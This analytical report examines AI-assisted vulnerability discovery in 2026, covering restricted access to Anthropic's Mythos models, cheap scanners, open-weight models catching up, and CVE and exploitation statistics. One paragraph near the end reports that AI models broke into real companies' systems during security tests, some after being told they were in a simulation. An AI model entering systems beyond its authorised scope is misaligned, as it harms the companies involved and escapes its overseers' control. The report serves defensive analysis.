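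Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 as nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. In the public exploit tests described earlier, however, GPT-5.5 came fairly close to Mythos Preview with the protections off but fell far behind with them on. Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor therefore lasted weeks for some tasks and longer for the hardest ones.

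Google was a launch partner in Glasswing on 7 April, so it could search its own products for vulnerabilities with a competitor's model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Google's cloud service also offered the model to approved organisations from the start, and since October its customers have been able to apply for Anthropic's three tiers.

### What cheaper systems can find

Restricting one model gives defenders a lead only if others can't do the same work with weaker models. Stanislav Fort, the founder of Aisle, argues that they often can. He attributes the advantage mostly to the system around a model that chooses the code to examine, checks the results and discards false reports.

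In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models the FreeBSD function in which Mythos Preview had found a 17-year-old overflow, and told them where the function's input came from. All eight recognised the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw, which depends on numbers that wrap around, was harder. Only one model worked it out fully, and another called the code robust.

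A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw after the FreeBSD function had been fixed. Fort tested six models three times each on both versions. All six found the flaw in the old code every time, but only one consistently accepted the fixed code, and three rejected it in every run. A model that reports a flaw in all code would get a perfect score on a test that used only the vulnerable version.

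These false alarms matter much more when nobody knows where the flaw is. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, 20 of them vulnerable. A model that flags all 20, but also 5% of the harmless functions, produces about 5,000 false reports, so only about one report in 250 is real. Fort acknowledges that his first experiments do not show that these models could discover the flaw and build an attack by themselves.

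Fort's next experiment came closer. *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that gives a cheap model one whole file at a time and then has the model review its own reports. Fort still chose the file, a 1,653-line one that contained the FreeBSD flaw. GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, found the flaw in two of three runs and raised no false alarm about it in the repaired file.

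Fort then ran the scanner on FreeBSD's entire kernel, about 35,000 files, without telling it where to look. Hundreds of reports survived the automatic review, and he examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Several described real bugs that nobody had fixed, including a memory error about 26 years old whose severity was still uncertain. These bugs were not necessarily as serious as the one Mythos Preview had found. Model costs for all the experiments came to less than $100.

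Fort argues that the scanner would have caught the famous flaw in any scan that included the file containing it, because the scanner reads each file separately. The scanner probably would have reported the flaw, but a reviewer who reads 40 of several hundred reports may not read that one.

Aisle's full system is stronger than this scanner. It had found 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities by the end of 2025, months before Glasswing, and Fort expects that the simple scanner would miss many of them. Fort also counts three new FreeBSD vulnerabilities each for Aisle and Anthropic in the same release cycle, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. Aisle, his company, sells such systems and three is a small number, but its three were not repeats of Anthropic's.

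The most ambitious search with a small model came in November. In *Look Here, Then Decide*, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) searched more than 4,000 C and C++ projects on three desktop machines and confirmed 187 memory-safety flaws. Fixed rules first picked out suspicious code, such as a copy operation without the length check that developers had added to a similar one elsewhere. A small open model then scored each candidate to decide which to read first. Stronger coding agents and human reviewers checked the candidates.

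The small model contributed less than the total of 187 flaws suggests. It scored a vulnerable function above a harmless one 73% of the time, but above the repaired version of the same function only 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For 21% of 75 known flaws, it ranked the faulty function among the project's top 25 candidates, 1.4 times as often as a random order would. The rules and the stronger agents probably contributed most to finding the flaws, so the total doesn't show what someone with only small models could find.

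Strong models still have an advantage in heavily examined code. De Wachter and colleagues cite a run in which a specialised OpenAI model confirmed and patched 948 Linux kernel flaws that could give an ordinary user more control of the machine. The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,280 per flaw.

These experiments suggest that restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders little or no lead on the easier flaws. The lead was larger for exploits. The FreeBSD exploit was too big to send in one message, so Mythos Preview split it across several. When Fort described the size limit to the cheap models, none of them suggested splitting the exploit. Some suggested other approaches, which he didn't test.

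### When open models catch up

Open-weight models matter most to how long a head start lasts, because anyone can download them, remove their safeguards and run them unobserved, and the developer can't withdraw them later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

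The estimate comes from matching models with similar results and comparing their release dates. On 70 self-contained tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 from February. On simulated company networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI warned that these comparisons did not show how soon open models would match the much larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

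In July, a joint assessment by the British and American governments' AI institutes suggested that leading US models were still ahead in cyberattack ability. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2% overall, while leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Some commentators had thought the lead was already over. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that progress in open models had made it pointless to debate the restrictions.

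Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, caught up with the Mythos models of early summer. Moonshot released it in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither completed AISI's hardest network. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. Uren was right about the direction but about five months early, and defenders could use that time.

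### How long the head start lasted

The release dates give a rough estimate of the lead each group had before anyone could download a comparable model.

| Group | Start of access to a Mythos model | Lead over open weights |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 or so organisations | 7 April, or a few weeks earlier for some | About 7 months |
| About 150 more organisations | From 2 June | About 5 months |
| Business customers, through scans only | 21 August | About 3 months |
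| Individuals and other organisations with approval | From 6 October | About 1 month |
| Everyone else | No access | None |

The seven-month figure assumes that Mythos 5 was at least as capable as Mythos Preview, because AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro only with Mythos 5. The figure fits a June forecast by Andrew Strait, an AISI official, who said open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). That same month, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months.

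The actual head start could have been much shorter. A criminal who found a reliable jailbreak for Fable 5 could have been using a Mythos model in June, two months after Glasswing began. A government or company might have a capable model that it never announced. Someone who only wanted to find flaws could have used a system like Aisle's before April.

The head start could also have been longer. AISI's comparison covers only attacks on three simulated networks, and Mythos 5 may still be better at finding unknown flaws or defeating a browser's protections. An attacker who downloads a large model also needs expensive hardware and has to build a system around the model.

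Each new closed model gives those with access to it another head start. If open models remain four to seven months behind, one comparable to Mythos 5.2 should appear between March and June 2027. Until then, Mythos 5.2 will give defenders a head start only on flaws that Kimi K3.1 Pro can't find or exploit, since attackers can already use Kimi to find and exploit the rest.

Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws in Firefox within seven months, but most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to other open-source projects still had no known patch when the Kimi weights were released.

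### The cost of restricting access

The main argument for restricting access to Mythos Preview is that if Anthropic had released it to everyone in April without safeguards, attackers could have written exploits for old flaws before maintainers had read the reports. Fixes made during the head start also protect people who never had access, if they use the same software and install the update.

That argument is weaker for software that no member of Glasswing uses. A safer Firefox doesn't help a regional bank when an attacker searches the bank's own accounting system for vulnerabilities. The same goes for a poor country whose hospitals use a local supplier's software. Anthropic's October rules take into account a country's legal environment and the risk that someone could force an organisation to hand over its access. These concerns are reasonable, but the rules may exclude honest defenders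 because of where they live.

At first, members had to keep their discoveries confidential, which critics said left smaller organisations exposed. Anthropic later allowed members to share findings responsibly, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

Open-source maintainers could apply for access from April, but individual researchers had no general route to a Mythos model until October. Fort objects to hiding such tools from the people who maintain software. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the concern that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm without approval may lose customers to one that has it, even if its staff are just as skilled.

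Anthropic could probably have reduced these drawbacks by offering scans earlier. The August scans gave customers the model's findings without letting them ask for exploits, and this approach doesn't seem to require a newer model. But more findings would have helped only organisations with people to act on them, and many maintainers were already overloaded.

Restricting access slows powerful states the least. China has companies such as Moonshot that can build comparable models, and the US government has a close relationship with Anthropic. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* mentions a report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the National Security Agency, which both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones. A small country without its own AI industry must either get a foreign company to approve its defenders or wait for an open model, which its attackers can download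 the same day.

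## What has changed in disclosed flaws and real attacks

The three views led to different predictions for 2026. Those who expect defenders to gain in the end predicted a surge of discoveries and fixes, with fewer attacks only later. Those who expect attackers to gain predicted more attacks soon. DeSouza warned of mass attacks using unknown flaws. In *The vulnerability flood is here*, McKerchar reports the security specialist Thomas Ptacek's prediction that AI agents would find serious, exploitable flaws faster than anyone could patch them. Those who expect little change predicted that attackers would keep using a few flaws and the same easy ways in, however many flaws others found.

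The first two views both predict a dangerous transition, so we can't use one bad year to choose between them, though it is a better test of the third.

### A hundred thousand records

In February 2026 FIRST, an international body for incident-response teams, forecast 59,427 new CVE records for the year. It raised the forecast to about 66,000 in June, according to *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026). By 13 November, with almost seven weeks of the year left, the security company VulnCheck had already counted 100,222, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). The counting site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025.

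Most of the growth in disclosures came during 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. It counts 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

A CVE record means that an organisation authorised to issue CVE numbers has described a flaw. Counting these records doesn't show how many flaws exist, or whether programmers are making more mistakes. A flaw from 1998 that someone finds in 2026 counts the same as one from last week. FIRST's researchers attributed the rise in records to changes in how people find and report flaws, and saw no general decline in software quality.

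Reporting habits can greatly change the number of disclosed flaws. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, part of the growth comes from flaws that would once have gone unrecorded, because the CVE programme has allowed more organisations to issue numbers. Linux developers number almost every bug, which has a similar effect. Companies also publish fixes in batches, and Greig notes that many of this year's disclosures came from a handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink.

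Duplicates add to the uncertainty. When two organisations assign separate numbers to the same flaw, one record should later be withdrawn, but some counts may still include it. This could explain part of the gap between VulnCheck's total and CVE.ICU's. The counts also miss flaws that never receive a number. Developers seldom request one for a flaw they fix before release, and Markovic notes in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) that cloud companies often fix flaws on their own servers without requesting one.

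Some of the extra records are serious flaws. Google gives its high-risk rating to flaws that attackers can exploit reliably, often on a wide scale, with a direct effect on the target. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that disclosures of such flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. They made up only about 3% of the total, and Google attributes the increase partly to the timing of vendors' announcements.

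### How much of the rise comes from AI

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI was behind the majority of the new records. VulnCheck could credit only 442 of them to Anthropic by 9 November, or about 0.5% of the year's total. Many other companies and researchers also search with AI, which may explain the gap. CVE records have no standard field to show that AI found a flaw, so any count of AI discoveries depends on finders mentioning it.

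The timing of the increase gives a rough check on Bressers' estimate. Greig, citing the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that submissions to the National Vulnerability Database were a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. If CVE records had grown at that rate all year, there would have been about 56,000 by mid-November. CVE.ICU counted about 42,000 more than that. Growth therefore sped up after March, and the new models are the most obvious possible cause.

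This estimate of AI's share could be too low, because some of the growth before April already came from AI. It could also be too high, because new reporting rules or large batches from a few vendors may have added records after March. AI software is also a new source of flaws. According to Markovic, more than 1,500 of the year's disclosures by August concerned AI-related products, but that is only about one in 40. AI probably accounts for most of the increase, though nobody has counted its share directly.

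Half of the flaws that Google identified as likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that Google rated 58% of the AI discoveries medium risk and 39% low, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. About 3% of each group was rated above medium, so the AI discoveries were apparently no more likely to be among the most dangerous flaws. Google thinks these differences arise largely because researchers tend to point their agents at important infrastructure.

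### More attacks, mostly on published flaws

Google knew of 141 flaws disclosed between January and August 2026 that attackers had already exploited, compared with 127 for all of 2025. The monthly average rose from about 10.5 to 18. The increase was much larger for high-risk flaws, from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in eight months, or four times as many per month.

Google says the growth came mainly from attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws, rather than from a large rise in zero-days, which are flaws exploited before a patch was publicly available. The average number of zero-days rose from eight a month to 11. Subtracting these from the totals leaves N-days, flaws exploited only after a patch was available, which rose from two or three a month to about seven. N-days account for more than half of the increase, although they were a minority of the exploited flaws in both years.

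The average of 11 zero-days a month makes the figures look more reassuring than they are. Mascellino reports 22 in August alone, so the other seven months averaged only about nine. August may be a fluke or the start of a rise. The average also means nearly 90 zero-days by the end of August. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Google report, counted 90 in all of 2025 and 100 in the record year, 2023. So 2026 will probably set a new record even if there was no flood of zero-days.

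VulnCheck's data also suggest that attackers are using published flaws faster. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time between a flaw's CVE record and the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. An increase in zero-days alone would have raised the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication, but that share fell from 28.93% to 23.43%.

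But in the same report, about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, close to the comparable figures for 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). If AI had made it much easier to turn new fixes into exploits, that number should have risen. The median could also have fallen because the new cases included fewer very old flaws.

Google itself says only that it is "possible" that attackers find AI useful for analysing patches and published exploit code. According to Cornelißen, CrowdStrike, another security company, found that when a demonstration exploit was public, 88% of attacks began within 48 hours of its release. People could copy public exploit code long before AI, so speed alone doesn't show that attackers used a model.

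The main counts of exploited flaws differ because they cover different things.

| Source | What it counts | 2026 figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Flaws disclosed and exploited in the same period | 141 by the end of August | About two thirds more per month than in 2025 |
| Garrity | Flaws of any age added to VulnCheck's catalogue | 495 by the end of June | 10% more than in the previous six months |
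| KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) | Flaws added to CISA's catalogue | 324 by 27 November | 45% more than the 224 given for 2025 |

All three counts rose, but by very different amounts. A later figure, from Cornelißen, puts VulnCheck's catalogue at 1,363 entries for 2026 by mid-November. If that total was counted the same way as the 495 for the first half, additions rose from about 80 a month to more than 190 a month afterwards. Such a sharp rise would be hard to reconcile with the slower growth of CISA's list, so the two VulnCheck totals may not be comparable.

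IT Brief New Zealand reports that in July the Zero Day Clock put the average time from disclosure to attack at minus eight hours, with more than 80% of exploited flaws attacked as zero-days. The average alone doesn't show that most flaws were zero-days, because a few very early attacks can make it negative. For example, if attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after disclosure and one flaw 100 days before it, the average is minus one day.

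The share of zero-days depends just as much on which flaws are counted. A count limited to recently published flaws will contain many zero-days, because attackers haven't had time to exploit the others. Google's count covers only recent flaws and implies that about 60% were zero-days. VulnCheck also includes old flaws that attackers have only recently started to use, and gets 23%. None of these percentages measures the share of attacks that use zero-days, because attackers may use one flaw against three victims and another against 30,000.

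### Why attackers have used so few AI-found flaws

Garrity combined his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. By July 2026 attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws on the combined list, or 1.3%. Of Anthropic's findings, 126 had CVE records and attackers had exploited one. Garrity concluded that the effect of AI had been "real but modest" and that the evidence did not justify the publicity.

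A fall in the share of disclosed flaws that are exploited is compatible with Google's report of more exploitation. Suppose people disclose 1,000 flaws one year and attackers exploit 14 of them. The next year people disclose 2,000 and attackers exploit 20. The exploited share has fallen from 1.4% to 1%, but attackers are exploiting 43% more flaws. VulnCheck's data show the same pattern. In the first half of 2026, the number of CVE records rose by 45% while the number of exploited flaws rose by 10%. If the share stays constant instead, the number of exploited flaws doubles when disclosures double.

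Garrity compared the 1.3% with VulnCheck's overall rate of 1.4% and concluded that AI-found flaws were no more likely to be exploited than others. But the two percentages measure different things. The overall rate is the number of flaws, old and new, added to the catalogue in six months, divided by the number of CVE records published in those months. The 1.3% is the share exploited within one group of mostly recent flaws.

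A fairer comparison is with other recent flaws. The overall rate implies about 35,000 records in the first half of the year, and attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws, or about 0.6%, within 31 days of publication. Counting later attacks would raise that figure somewhat. AI-found flaws may therefore be more attractive to attackers than other new flaws, perhaps because researchers aim their agents at important software. But 14 cases are too few to be sure, and the true rate for AI-found flaws could easily be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

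A low exploitation rate has several possible explanations, and they support different views. One is that AI found the flaws, maintainers fixed them and most users installed the patches before anyone attacked, which is what defenders hope for. Garrity favours this explanation and expects access to the best models to help defenders more than attackers for now.

The low figure could also reflect the delay between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of Garrity's report, shows that attackers first used 116 of the 495 flaws on or before the day of publication, 75 within the next month, 156 later in the first year, and 148 after more than a year. Many AI-found flaws had been public for a few months at most by July, so attackers may exploit more of them later. Many others had no CVE record, partly because maintainers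 were slow to fix them, and Garrity's comparison would have missed attacks on unpublished flaws.

Poor visibility also lowers the count. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines, called canaries, to see what attackers try. The canaries recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. Canaries mostly attract people who scan the whole internet, so they are unlikely to record an exploit that a spy uses against five diplomats.

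According to Charrier and colleagues, defenders may miss attacks on routers and security appliances, which often can't run the software that detects intruders. They may also miss attacks on browsers, which made up less than 10% of the zero-days of 2025. Google attributes that low share partly to better protections and partly to attackers hiding their work more carefully. These counts are therefore most likely to miss the best-resourced attackers, who are also the most able to use AI to find zero-days.

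Finally, most of the flaws may be useless to attackers, as Elze argues. Attackers' choice of targets in 2026 gives his argument some support. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that 163 of VulnCheck's 495 exploited flaws were in systems for managing websites, many of them in WordPress plug-ins, and 68 were in devices at the edge of a network. Attackers already favoured these targets before Mythos. But they can attack the same targets more often, and Elze's argument doesn't explain why they exploited so many more high-risk flaws.

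Defenders have begun to sort flaws by danger because they can't treat 100,000 of them alike. In June CISA ordered US federal agencies to set deadlines for fixing flaws based on whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst case an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check for intruders. Since 26 October curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that more volunteers can help. Public reports also show attackers the flaw before a fix exists, but that risk is easier to accept for minor flaws.

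### A zero-day exploit written with AI

On 11 May 2026 Google described a criminal group that had a working zero-day exploit, meaning one for a flaw unknown to the program's maintainers. Google said this was the first zero-day exploit by an attacker that it believed had been developed with AI. Google did not name the target, a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web page. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code from a phone.

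According to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*, this was a logic flaw. The exploit took advantage of the program's fixed assumption about what it could trust. As with the password-reset mistake, neither fuzzing nor memory protections would have helped. Attacking it was much easier than exploiting a browser, and probably more typical of what criminals would attempt first.

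Google was highly confident that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. Signs in the code included a made-up severity score, detailed help text and textbook-style Python formatting (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Criminals have little reason to rate the severity of their own exploits, but language models often add such details unasked.

These signs are good evidence that AI wrote the program but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google may have had other evidence for that part of its conclusion.

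The group planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but mistakes in its implementation probably interfered. Google reported the flaw to the maintainers, who patched it, and says its discovery may have prevented the attacks. The plan supports deSouza's prediction of mass zero-day attacks, though the outcome also fits Guo and colleagues' point that current AI makes it easier for attackers to work at scale than to work reliably. An attacker who bypasses the second factor normally still needs a password, so even this attack might have depended on stolen passwords, which Elze considers more important than unknown flaws.

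Other confirmed cases involve AI less directly. A defensive AI agent from the company Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let anyone run commands without logging in. Attackers learned of the flaw when it was announced in February. One group exploited it within four days, and five more within a week. Some stole data or installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. By July, attackers had also exploited AI-found flaws in Windows and the Linux kernel, according to VulnCheck. Google calls such cases an early indicator, not an established trend.

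An AI model can itself be the attacker. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during security tests after being told they were in a simulation. The Record reported that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test, and CNN reported that a Meta model entered another company's systems.

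### Evidence that could separate the views

The record so far fits parts of all three views. Defenders disclosed far more flaws than attackers are known to have used, which fits the first view, but exploitation rose instead of falling. Attackers exploited more flaws, and perhaps did so faster, as expected under the second view, but zero-days did not multiply as deSouza and others feared. Attackers also ignored almost all the new flaws, as expected under the third view, but the fourfold increase for high-risk flaws fits less well with its prediction that the danger would stay much the same.

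Most of these figures also end in June or August. Attackers could not download an open model comparable to Mythos 5 until November, so the counts mainly cover a period when defenders had better access. The number of zero-days in the first half of 2027 will be a fairer test. If it stays near nine a month, fears of a large increase will look exaggerated, but if August's total of 22 becomes normal, defenders' early access may have only delayed the problem.

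Separate exploitation figures for each kind of software would be more useful than a single total. If defenders are gaining, attackers should find fewer usable flaws in programs that update themselves, such as Firefox, even while attacks on neglected devices increase. The totals from Google, VulnCheck and CISA can't show this by themselves, because a rise in one group may offset a fall in the other. Researchers also need to know how many victims could have installed a fix, since slow patching and a shortage of patches call for different remedies.

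AI's contribution would be easier to measure if CVE records had a field for how each flaw was found. Without one, Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* is a partial substitute because it breaks down counts since 2020 by the organisations that report the flaws. Growth at hundreds of established organisations would suggest better searching, while growth at a few new ones would suggest a change in reporting habits.

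Anthropic could test whether attackers and defenders are finding the same flaws by checking each zero-day that investigators catch in a real attack against its list of nearly 38,000 candidates. It could do this without publishing any secrets. If many of the zero-days were already on the list, faster reporting and repair would prevent attacks. If almost none were, attackers are finding flaws that Anthropic's searches miss, and clearing the backlog would protect people less than Mozilla's argument implies.

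The third view depends most on how break-ins begin. If Google's next two *M-Trends* reports again find that about a third of break-ins started with an exploit, Elze will have been largely right about ordinary organisations, whatever happens to the number of CVE records. A rise to half or more would mean that easily made exploits had changed which threats those organisations should prioritise.
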